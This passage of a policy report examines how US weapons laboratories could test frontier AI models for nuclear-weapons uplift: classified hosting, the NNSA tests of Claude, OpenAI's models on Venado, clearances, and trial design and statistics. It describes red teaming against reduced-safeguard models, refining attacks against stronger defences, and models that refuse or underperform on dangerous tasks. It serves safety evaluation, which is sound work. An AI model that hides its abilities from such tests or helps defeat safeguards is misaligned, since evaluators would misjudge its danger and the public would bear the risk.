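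But government copies may differ from the public product in other ways. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". For testers, such a copy would be closer to a version with reduced safeguards than to the public one.

When a model runs on a laboratory supercomputer, the classified information stays with the people who already guard it, but the developer has to trust the laboratory's administrators with model weights that may be worth more than the supercomputer. CSIS describes unreleased weights as high-value targets for foreign spies and warns that networks without an outside connection are still vulnerable to cyberattack. It adds that any intrusion near nuclear systems could look like preparation for an attack on them, even if the thieves wanted only commercial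 secrets. A model stored there might therefore be better guarded but also draw more serious attention.

If the developer had a secure room on its own premises, the laboratory's experts would travel there to test the model. The company could install a new version days after training it, before any outsider had a copy. It would still need security approval and would have to separate the room's computers from its own network. No publicly described nuclear-related test of an AI model has used this arrangement. It would suit a developer that expects frequent tests, because the room would stay in use from one model to the next, but a single test would hardly justify the effort.

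An ordinary connection is by far the easiest to set up because many of the experts already have one. According to Anthropic, Livermore began extending Claude for Enterprise, a commercial product, to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to government users in August 2026 through a service with FedRAMP authorization, the federal approval for unclassified cloud products.

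Testers on unclassified systems can also work with many versions of a model at once. Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with prototypes of new protections. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defenses.

A weapons designer using such a connection could apply expert knowledge to judge the answers but could not ask the most revealing questions. If the model correctly stated a secret, the designer would have to report it, and the government might need to remove the transcript from a commercial server.

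A classified cloud seems the best place for the main test of nuclear risk, with an ordinary connection as a supplement. The cloud lets experts ask secret questions without waiting for a laboratory to prepare a machine. They can ask unclassified questions over the ordinary connection to see how the full product behaves.

### The NNSA tests of Claude

The first known test of this kind began in 2024. Anthropic's announcement of a national laboratory event dates the start of the partnership to April of that year, while its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, date the formal partnership to February. Both may be right, since the parties could have agreed in February and begun testing in April, after the Claude 3 models were released.

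Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle model in a family of three. Anthropic had already released a more capable one, Claude 3 Opus, so a reassuring result for Sonnet would not have shown what the company's best model could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, outperformed Opus on most published benchmarks. NNSA moved on to testing it during a pilot program that Axios reported would run through February 2025.

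The work continued after the pilot's planned end. In August 2025 Anthropic described a year of red teaming "in a secure environment" before the two sides began to develop protections, and said the evaluations were continuing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership also aimed to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings. NNSA may therefore have been learning both whether Claude was dangerous and whether its own staff could use it.

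The tests probably ran on a Top Secret cloud operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Anthropic has said that the environment was Top Secret, and Axios reported that Anthropic used its partnership with AWS to prepare Claude for government use. ClearanceJobs notes that Amazon operates restricted cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work. The location is a strong inference, since none of these sources explicitly says that the tests ran in one of those regions.

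It is less clear how the testers handled Restricted Data. In June 2026 NNSA described a newer Amazon cloud as the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, which appears to mean approval for use across NNSA sites. If the 2024 tests ran in an Amazon cloud, that cloud presumably had either a narrower approval for such data or none. A narrower approval would have let the testers include Restricted Data in their questions freely. If the cloud had no approval, they would have had to keep Restricted Data out of their questions, do the most sensitive grading on another system, and plan for the possibility that Claude would produce Restricted Data itself.

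According to Scientific American, Claude was apparently the first large language model to operate inside classified systems when it arrived on Palantir's platform in late 2024. NNSA's tests had begun months earlier. Both can be true if the magazine meant a model in regular use, since NNSA's tests were a pilot for a small group of experts.

The number of testers and the amount of computing they used are not public. In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that DOE was reviewing its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology.

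### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that opened in April 2024, contains 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, on Venado. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy o1 or another o-series model, and that researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it.

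Los Alamos first used Venado for unclassified science. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published that May, describes the move to a classified network, which the laboratory had planned from the beginning. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but referred only to the "latest o-series" models.

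Seven months passed between the announcements of the agreement and of a working model. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and its successor, GPT-5, on August 7, so the model on Venado was already a generation behind. Researchers who want help with calculations can accept such a delay, but a safety test that took as long to set up would finish well after the model's public release.

Los Alamos presents Venado as a research tool whose uses include studying aging plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second use could include work on AI safety, but the laboratory does not describe any test of o3 itself. Los Alamos and OpenAI had worked together on safety before the classified installation. The laboratory says these earlier projects improved AI safety and assessed the reasoning of o1, and IFLScience describes a 2024 project on how scientists could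 safely use ChatGPT-4o in biology. No public source shows safety tests of OpenAI's models on Venado's classified network.

Venado shows that a leading developer will let a weapons laboratory run a proprietary model on a machine the laboratory controls. The same hardware could host a nuclear safety test if OpenAI agreed. In July 2026, NNSA announced plans for two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, with newer Nvidia chips (NNSA, 2026). The plans do not guarantee any time for safety testers, who would compete with the scientists for whom the laboratory is buying the machines.

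### NNSA's cloud for Restricted Data

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, set up with AWS, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data. A spokesperson told FedScoop that no earlier cloud had received enterprise authorization for this type of data, which is "unique to our mission" (*NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, 2026). The cloud connects NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites so staff can share tools. ClearanceJobs expects it to reduce the need to move data physically between isolated sites.

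The new cloud could make classified testing much easier. Experts at Livermore and Los Alamos could test the same copy of a model and compare results without sending drives across the country. A second developer's model could use protections that NNSA had already approved for the first. But the cloud is authorized only up to Secret, so tests that involve Top Secret nuclear information would still need another system.

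NNSA turned to the cloud partly to get computing capacity faster. Administrator Brandon Williams said at an Amazon event on the day of the announcement that the agency could no longer rely on "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle" if it wanted to keep up with industry. At that pace, a computer ordered for one model would arrive after several newer generations of models had come out.

No public source shows safety tests running on this cloud, though NNSA could run them there without announcing them. The agency lists engineering, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses, along with the Genesis Mission, a program Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported on an earlier pilot in which NNSA's weapons office was paying Amazon to try out AI ideas in a classified cloud. The agency described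 the pilot's aim as improving national security capabilities.

### What an isolated copy leaves out

A public chatbot combines a model with many other services, and an isolated copy of the model usually lacks most of them. Some of the missing services would make the model more dangerous and others would make it safer, so tests of the isolated copy can understate or overstate the danger of the public chatbot.

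Web search is one of the features that make a chatbot more dangerous. The public can use it to find obscure reports and connect them, much as Howard Morland did by hand in 1978. An isolated model has to rely on what it learned in training. The laboratory could load a collection of public documents onto the classified system, but the choice of documents would affect the result. If weapons scientists picked only the relevant reports, they would be doing the hardest part of the work for the model. A large, mixed collection would make a fairer test, though it would still be much smaller than the internet.

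Tools cause a similar problem. Many models can write a program, run it, notice an error and try again, and a test that doesn't let them do this would underrate them. Staff can set up a closed-off area on the classified network where the model can run programs. But if they want to know what the model could do for an outsider with no access to weapons software, they should not give it the laboratory's own.

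A laboratory that tests a model without the developer's safeguards may get answers that most public users would never receive. Developers screen conversations with separate systems and can suspend suspicious accounts. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for instance, is separate from Claude and monitors a share of public Claude conversations. Testing the model alone would still give a fair indication of what a spy could get from stolen weights.

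Agents are harder to reproduce. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with little human help, and developers can now run large teams of agents that divide up a problem and check one another's work. As a hypothetical example, if one copy of a model needed 32 chips and could serve 40 agents at a time, a team of 2,000 agents would need 50 copies and 1,600 chips, more than 60 percent of Venado's Grace Hopper chips. A test with a single agent could miss a project that a large team could complete.

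Test results go out of date when the developer updates the model. NNSA's experts had been questioning Claude 3 Sonnet for only about two months when Anthropic released its successor. A developer can also add search or new tools without changing the weights, so matching hashes would not prove that the public product is still the one NNSA tested.

Testers can estimate some of these gaps by putting unclassified questions, about as hard as the secret ones, to both the isolated copy and the full product online. If the isolated copy scored 40 percent and the full product 60 percent, search and tools would probably matter on the secret questions too. The gap on those questions might be quite different in size, because the web has plenty of material on ordinary engineering and much less on the details of weapons. To measure the effect directly, the laboratory would need to give the isolated model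 the same tools and a large library, then ask it the secret questions again.

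## Security clearances for people and companies

Only people with security clearances may put classified questions to a model or read its answers. Weapons scientists have clearances, but most have not spent their careers working with language models. A developer's engineers are usually better at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and model variants to bring out a model's full ability. Most of these engineers have never needed a clearance, and getting one takes months.

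### Q, L, Secret and Top Secret

Most federal agencies grant clearances at the Confidential, Secret and Top Secret levels. The Department of Energy (DOE) also grants two of its own, Q and L, for access to Restricted Data. A Q is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and an L to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). This equivalence applies to the background check but not to what the holder may read. DOE's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs its clearances, sets the limits on access as follows.

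| Clearance | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Up to Secret | None |
| Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | None |
| L | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
| Q | Up to Top Secret | All levels |

A State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance who visits Livermore cannot read a Secret report on warhead design. The Defense Department can admit its own staff to Restricted Data under separate rules. An L clearance would not be enough for that report either, so anyone who used NNSA's new Amazon cloud for the most sensitive questions it allows would need a Q clearance.

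A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the particular information. For example, a Livermore laser physicist with a Q clearance has no right to read the transcripts of a classified AI test at the same lab unless their work requires it.

Agencies also put some subjects into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. DOE sorts its most sensitive weapons data into numbered "Sigma" categories, and Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices. A test of whether a model could help terrorists would probably involve that subject, so some people with a Q clearance might need further approval to grade it.

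Agencies are supposed to recognize one another's clearances, a practice called reciprocity. A final Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department should carry over to a DOE Q clearance, and a final Secret to an L (ClearanceJobs, *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year*, 2022). DOE accepts the other agency's investigation but still decides whether the person needs to know its secrets. Reciprocity requires agencies to see one another's records, and MeriTalk reports that government auditors found weaknesses in the data and the computer systems. Reciprocity is simpler within DOE, where a clearance from one site counts at all the others, so a Los Alamos scientist can join a test at Livermore without a new application.

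### From application to decision

An engineer cannot apply for a clearance independently. A laboratory or agency has to request it and explain what classified work the person will do. DOE forbids requests meant to create "a pool of employees with pre-existing security clearances" or to prepare for unspecified classified work. A developer therefore needs a definite project before it can have engineers cleared to work with NNSA.

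The engineer then fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. DOE security staff check that the form is complete, and a federal employee approves it for investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the government's background investigations, checks records and interviews people who know the applicant.

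DOE staff decide the case in a stage called adjudication. They must approve the clearance if they have no information that raises a concern. If they do have such information, they can send written questions, interview the applicant, ask for financial records or arrange a psychological evaluation. They consult counterintelligence officers about worrying foreign connections, although dual citizenship alone is not a warning sign.

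If doubts remain, the case goes to administrative review under 10 CFR part 710, which the Department of Energy (2016) revised to streamline disputed cases. The applicant can answer the concerns in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, the head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office said 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure comes from outside DOE, but it suggests a typical engineer is more likely to be delayed than refused.

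Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue after approval. DOE also withdraws a clearance once the holder no longer needs it. The sponsor has three working days to report the change, and the security office has three more to act. If a developer tests one model in spring and another in autumn, its engineers could lose their clearances over the summer unless they have a continuing program of work. DOE can reapprove them within 24 months without starting over, provided that the last investigation is less than seven years old, a drug test is negative and no new concerns have arisen.

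### Waiting times

The table shows the average number of days for a first clearance. Officials gave DOE's figures for October to December 2025 in the NISPPAC (2026) transcript. ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's figures for defense contractors in September 2026.

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, Top Secret level (Q) | 4 | 108 | 29 | 141 |
| DOE, Secret level (L) | 6 | 71 | 16 | 93 |
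| DCSA, Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| DCSA, Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

DOE's averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, while DCSA's new averages include every case. If nine people waited 141 days and one waited 400, the average would be 141 days by DOE's method and 167 days by DCSA's new method.

A fairer comparison uses DCSA's older method, which also excluded the slowest tenth of cases. By that measure, DCSA's Top Secret cases took 227 days and its Secret cases 156 in the same three months, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). DOE was 86 days faster at the higher level. Adjudication probably explains much of the gap. DCSA had finished many pending investigations, which sent many files to its adjudicators at once. By March 2026, they had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases.

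DOE's Top Secret-level cases averaged 105 days in early 2022 and between 144 and 174 days in fiscal 2024, so the recent figure of 141 days is better than in fiscal 2024 but worse than in early 2022. The older figures may be too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of the government timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, and that much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the waits.

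In *Personnel Vetting*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, Czyz (2026) reported that the fastest 90 percent of first Top Secret clearances across the government took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. These averages are a poor guide for a technology company because they include many military recruits. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) reports that contractors' waits are significantly different.

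The number of pending investigations is an early sign of future delays. It fell from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026), then rose above 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) attributes the rise to alerts from the automated checks on existing clearance holders and to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. Investigations nevertheless kept getting faster. DCSA has begun using AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a human, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). Contractors still waited about eight months for a Top Secret clearance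 that September, so any time saved had not yet brought the whole process close to hours.

### Facility clearances

A company needs a facility clearance before it can access classified information, under 32 CFR part 117, the government's rulebook for contractors that handle secrets. DOE handles these clearances for its own contractors, and DCSA handles them for the military's. A separate rule, 10 CFR part 1016, covers private companies that use Restricted Data under a DOE permit, mainly for civilian nuclear work. It also requires their staff to have the right clearance and a need to know.

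A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own; an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific need. The company signs a security agreement and appoints one official to run security and another to watch for insider threats. Both need personal clearances at the level of the facility clearance, as do the company's senior manager and board chair. Other directors can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. A foreign chief executive would be a serious obstacle, since DOE grants clearances only to US citizens.

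A company whose engineers see secrets only at Livermore can get a facility clearance without having a secure room or permission to store classified material. This can save a lot of time. Contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting a secure facility was taking 12 to 18 months, largely because of a backlog at a single accrediting organization. A pilot program lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's cleared systems instead of their own, though it is not clear that these systems could hold Restricted Data.

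DCSA had between 350 and 360 facility clearance cases in March 2026 and said processing times were falling, but it did not give an average. It was also drafting a handbook to help newcomers avoid rejection of their applications.

### Foreign investors and non-citizen researchers

The government also checks companies for foreign ownership, control or influence. It looks for any foreign person or organization with the power, even if unused, to affect a company's decisions in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work. Each company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, income and agreements on Standard Form 328.

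Foreign investment rarely disqualifies a company from a clearance, but the company may have to limit the investor's influence. The usual limits become stricter as the foreign stake grows.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect on access to nuclear secrets |
|---|---|---|
| A minority stake with no right to choose a director | The board formally resolves to keep the investor away from secrets | Little |
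| A minority stake with a seat on the board | A security control agreement, with cleared US directors overseeing classified work | Little |
| Control of the company | A special security agreement | The government must usually find that access serves the national interest |
| Control, which the investor agrees to give up | A proxy agreement or voting trust, under which cleared US citizens vote the shares | Little |

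Congress has removed the requirement for a national-interest finding for certain companies whose owners are in closely allied countries. Leading AI developers would mostly belong in the first two rows of the table. OpenAI has taken money from SoftBank of Japan and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic has taken money from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, but none of these investors controls either company. Foreign investment has not prevented OpenAI from doing classified work, since its cleared employees already support its work for the Pentagon.

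The paperwork is harder for AI companies than for a typical defense supplier, which may have few foreign dealings. An AI developer may have thousands of foreign business customers, plus data centers and research partners abroad. Industry representatives complained to NISPPAC that one question on the form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days, so one that raises billions of dollars every few months might have to update the form almost continuously.

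AI companies recruit worldwide, so some of their employees may be ineligible for a clearance, which requires US citizenship and not just permanent residence. DOE can grant limited access to a non-citizen with rare skills if the need is urgent and no qualified citizen is available. That access covers only information that the government could release to the person's country, and the general rules for contractors exclude Restricted Data from it.

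Suppose the person best at drawing out a new model's physics skills is Canadian. An American colleague might get a Q clearance but could not describe a secret problem to the Canadian to get advice. Even a vague question might reveal what worried the weapons scientists. The American might also report to a manager without a clearance, who would have to judge the work without seeing it.

Cleared engineers remain restricted after they leave the laboratory, because DOE's ban on confirming nuclear secrets (10 CFR part 1045) also applies outside it. An engineer who returned from Livermore to improve the company's filter for nuclear questions would have to avoid hinting, even through the choice of examples, at which of the model's answers had been right. Some companies may prefer to give the classified testing and the filter work to different people.

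### An example with five engineers

Suppose a developer agrees to send five engineers, all US citizens, to help Livermore staff with elicitation. On January 4, 2027, DOE receives complete applications for those who need clearances. If DOE's latest average processing times still apply, the schedule would look like this.

| Engineer | Work | Clearance | Average decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elicitation engineers | Read the model's answers beside the weapons scientists and suggest better prompts and tools | Q, perhaps with a compartment | May 25 |
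| Systems engineer | Repairs the software that runs the model once the computer holds secrets | Q | May 25 |
| Task designer | Hears Secret briefings on who might seek a weapon, then drafts practice problems | L | April 7 |
| Training engineer | Prepares a reduced-safeguard model at the company | None | No wait |

The whole group might not be ready by May 25, because DOE's average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Each applicant has a one in ten chance of being in that tenth, so if the three Q cases are independent, the chance that at least one falls there is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. AI engineers with family abroad or many foreign colleagues may face a higher risk of delay, because investigators have more to check.

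The company's own clearance could take even longer, especially if its chief executive has never held a clearance. The laboratory might avoid this delay by bringing in the engineers as individual consultants, whom DOE can clear. The developer would then have to accept that its employees answer to Livermore while they work there.

Some work can proceed during the 20 weeks before late May. The training engineer can deliver the reduced-safeguard model within days, and laboratory staff can install it and check that it works. Meanwhile, the other engineers can practice with the weapons scientists on hard but unclassified problems, such as questions about civilian reactors. They can also write a manual and package their best prompts and tools as software for the laboratory. After April, the task designer's problems would need a classification review, because someone who has heard secret briefings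 might accidentally reveal secret information.

By late May the developer might well have released a newer model. The clearances would still be useful because they belong to people rather than to a model version, so the next test could start without the wait for clearances.

### Ways around the wait

Interim access is the most direct shortcut. DOE can grant temporary eligibility for urgent operational or contractual reasons, or in exceptional circumstances. An imminent model release might qualify, although no public case shows that it would. The full investigation might later uncover a serious problem, after the engineer has already learned the secrets. Interim access is different from the preliminary decisions that let about 80 percent of newly vetted government workers start their jobs early, because starting a job does not give anyone access to Restricted Data.

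A developer could instead rely on one or two cleared liaisons. It might hire someone who recently left a weapons laboratory, because DOE can reapprove a lapsed clearance fairly quickly. A liaison can watch the tests and notice when a model is performing below its ability. But no single engineer understands all of a frontier model's training, tools and agents. A liaison who gets stuck cannot show the problem to an uncleared specialist who could solve it. The work also stops if the liaison resigns.

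Uncleared engineers can contribute directly by working on sanitized tasks. Laboratory experts write unclassified problems that require similar skills, the engineers find prompts and tools that improve the model's score, and laboratory staff apply those methods to the secret questions. However, these methods may not transfer to the secret questions. Raising a score from 30 to 60 percent on reactor problems does not show that the same prompts would help with weapons problems, and the engineers would not find out if the prompts failed.

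Teaching AI skills to people who already have clearances looks like the best basis for regular testing. Most knowledge about elicitation is unclassified, so developers can share it freely with a laboratory, but the laboratory cannot share nuclear secrets with people who lack clearances. Livermore's staff have also had access to Claude since 2025, so many probably have some experience using it. However, the developer may keep its newest techniques as trade secrets, and a physicist who tests models part-time will rarely be as skilled as someone who works on them every day. The laboratory could then conclude that a model lacks an ability when the testers had only prompted it poorly. A cleared liaison from the developer could catch many of those errors, so clearing one or two liaisons is a better use of scarce clearances than clearing a whole team.

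## Designing and running the test

Once the testers have clearances and the model is running on an approved computer, the laboratory has to turn a broad worry into something it can measure. The question "Could this model help someone build a nuclear weapon?" is too vague to test, because the answer depends on who is asking, where they are stuck and what help they already have.

### From a threat to a list of tasks

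The designers begin by naming an actor and a goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 sets two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerns state programs with moderate resources. A model could greatly help people with basic training without providing anything new to a state's scientists.

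*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed public example, a trial that Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran on an unreleased model. In the nuclear part, participants played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a budget of $75,000, who wanted to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. Nobody who had completed more than two courses in nuclear science could take part. The scenario left out weapon design, the subject on which the weapons laboratories' knowledge matters most.

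The designers then split the actor's path into stages, because a model may help a lot with one stage and hardly at all with another. Suppose a plan has four stages, and the actor's chances of completing them are 90, 90, 50 and 20 percent. If the chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 8 percent of the time. A model that made one of the easy stages certain would raise this to 9 percent, but one that doubled the chance at the hardest stage would raise it to 16 percent. Cleared experts should therefore spend most of their time on the hard stages. Information about which stages are hard may itself be secret.

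For each stage, the designers need tasks whose answers graders can check and outsiders cannot easily look up. Anthropic mostly uses long tasks with many steps instead of single questions, because a real project can fail at many points. The weapons laboratories could also draw on their records of past mistakes, the "blind alleys" mentioned in Judge Warren's ruling. A tester could describe an approach that once wasted a program's time and see whether the model notices the problem.

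Uplift is the difference a model makes, so the test also needs a comparison. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group an ordinary search engine. A textbook would be a weaker comparison, and a human expert would be the right one for testing whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023, and the choice of date affects the result. If a novice had a 10 percent chance of finishing a task in 2023 and each of three model generations added 5 percentage points, the third model would add only 5 points over the second but 15 over the 2023 tools.

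Control groups can also cheat by using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Secure rooms where phones aren't allowed make cheating harder during test sessions, but not after participants go home.

The laboratory next chooses which version of the model to test. Testers can start with a version that has reduced safeguards, then ask the release version the questions that drew dangerous answers, to see which answers its safeguards stop. They should also put the same elicitation effort into every model, such as 200 hours of work with a fixed list of tools. Otherwise a new model may look more dangerous only because the testers worked harder on it.

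### Grading and deciding

In the study by Gupta and colleagues, at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If two graders differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, another expert also graded the plan.

A written scale helps, but experts can still disagree when they use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with looser safeguards for vetted users, describes a scale for uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches and 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, which is about a 3, and another gave it 0. A laboratory should report the individual scores and find out why they differ, because the average of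 2 would match none of the experts' opinions.

The laboratory should decide before the test what result would count as worrying. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of a scale's range. The gain had to appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to improve old ones. Only the radiological part met this rule. In the nuclear part, graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 26 percent of cases, but good answers did not reliably lead to better plans.

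Everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model, and the control group did not come back to revise theirs without it. Some of the improvement over the old plans could therefore have come from the extra day's work. Requiring a gain in new plans as well protects against a false alarm caused by the extra time.

Thresholds can also change between tests. In a virology trial, Anthropic first treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign, then lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. Anthropic disclosed the change, which did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6 because its users averaged 6.6 errors. Outsiders would not know if a laboratory made such a change in a classified test.

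### Three kinds of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials as the main ways to test models for misuse. In a classified evaluation, the automated assessment would usually be a fixed set of questions with secret answers. The staffing entries below are estimates based on how each format works.

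| Format | What it can show | Cleared experts needed | Repeating it on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | That the model can give a dangerous answer, and how a tester got it | A few, for weeks, each time | Only roughly, because testers learn and change their approach |
| Fixed questions with secret answers | How much the model knows about the chosen subjects | Several to write the set; few to run it if software can grade the answers | Easy, until models answer nearly everything correctly |
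| Controlled uplift trial | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Enough to grade every plan, and perhaps cleared participants too | Possible, but with new participants and the same conditions |

Red teaming is the best way to find dangers that nobody anticipated, because testers can follow up a surprising answer. It is much weaker as proof of safety. If 50 independent attempts produce no dangerous answer, the model could still give one in as many as about 6 percent of attempts. Expert testers may also get more out of a model than novices would. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

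A fixed question set takes time to write but can run on each new model within hours. If the questions never leave a classified network, developers cannot accidentally train a model on them. Nemesys guarded against accidental training in an earlier test for Amazon by leaving out questions that appeared word for word in a public set, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). However, fixed sets become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its automated tests for the higher biological threshold were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to help rule out danger.

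Outsiders cannot check whether the secret questions are any good. Trump's June 2026 order on cyber testing created a classified benchmarking process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. A nuclear question set that one laboratory wrote and graded would have the same problem. Los Alamos and Livermore could reduce the problem by checking each other's questions.

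Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but they need the most people. The nuclear part of Amazon's trial produced 180 plans, because 45 of the 135 participants wrote two. Each plan required two technical readings, so the 11 technical experts had to do at least 360, or about 33 each. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months, during which the developer may release another model. Scores from different trials are also hard to compare when conditions change. Anthropic's virology groups, for example, had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

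In a trial on weapon design, participants working with the model might produce Restricted Data, so uncleared students would be a poor choice. The laboratories employ many scientists with Q clearances who have never worked on weapons. These scientists could stand in for a state's new recruits, but they would be less convincing as terrorists with little training.

A sensible program would use red teaming to find the topics where a model seems dangerous, turn those findings into fixed questions, and ask every new model the same questions. It would run uplift trials only on models whose scores jump.

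### How many testers are enough

Suppose 20 cleared scientists take part in an uplift trial. Three of the 10 who work without the model complete the task, compared with six of the 10 who work with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance alone could produce a split at least as uneven as six successes to three. It takes the nine successes as given and assumes that the model made no difference, so that chance determined which group each success fell into. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine people out of 20, and in 62,120 of them the split is at least that uneven, in either direction. Dividing the second number by the first gives a p-value of about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a result statistically significant. With three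 successes in the control group, nine of the 10 people using the model would have had to succeed to meet that threshold.

A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the model is harmless, because the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall in the success rate to a 60-point rise. Even if the model doubled the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, a trial with 10 people in each group would reach statistical significance only about 12 percent of the time.

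To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that doubling, the trial would need between 42 and 49 people in each group, depending on the calculation method. Fisher's test is conservative and needs a number near the top of that range, so the laboratory should plan for about 100 participants in total. Amazon's nuclear comparison had 46 people writing new plans with the model and 89 without it, which would usually be enough to detect such a jump on a single pass-or-fail measure. But the researchers used many measures and corrected for the extra chances of a false alarm. With 20 measures, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, so the trial could still miss a moderate effect.

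Few laboratories could spare 100 cleared scientists to test one model. They can get more information from a small group by scoring each plan on a scale, because a pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They can also give each person several tasks, some with the model and some without. Ten people doing five tasks each still provide less information than 50 people doing one task each, because a strong physicist will tend to do well on all five.

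The usual standard of proof may also be wrong for this purpose. Researchers require a low p-value to avoid reporting effects that do not exist, but for a laboratory testing for nuclear danger, missing a real effect is worse. The laboratory could treat six successes against three as a reason to run a larger trial. It could also report what the small trial had the power to detect, as the STREAM standard recommends.

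### How a test can give the wrong answer

Testers can easily mistake a model's refusal for a lack of knowledge. Amazon's Nova Premier refused 17 percent of 120 biology prompts and partly deflected another 18 percent, which left 78 direct answers. If a model like this could correctly answer 80 percent of the prompts but testers marked every refusal or deflection as wrong, it would score only 52 percent. Testers can spot the problem by counting refusals separately and comparing the release version with one that has reduced safeguards. These steps may not remove the problem entirely, since Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks.

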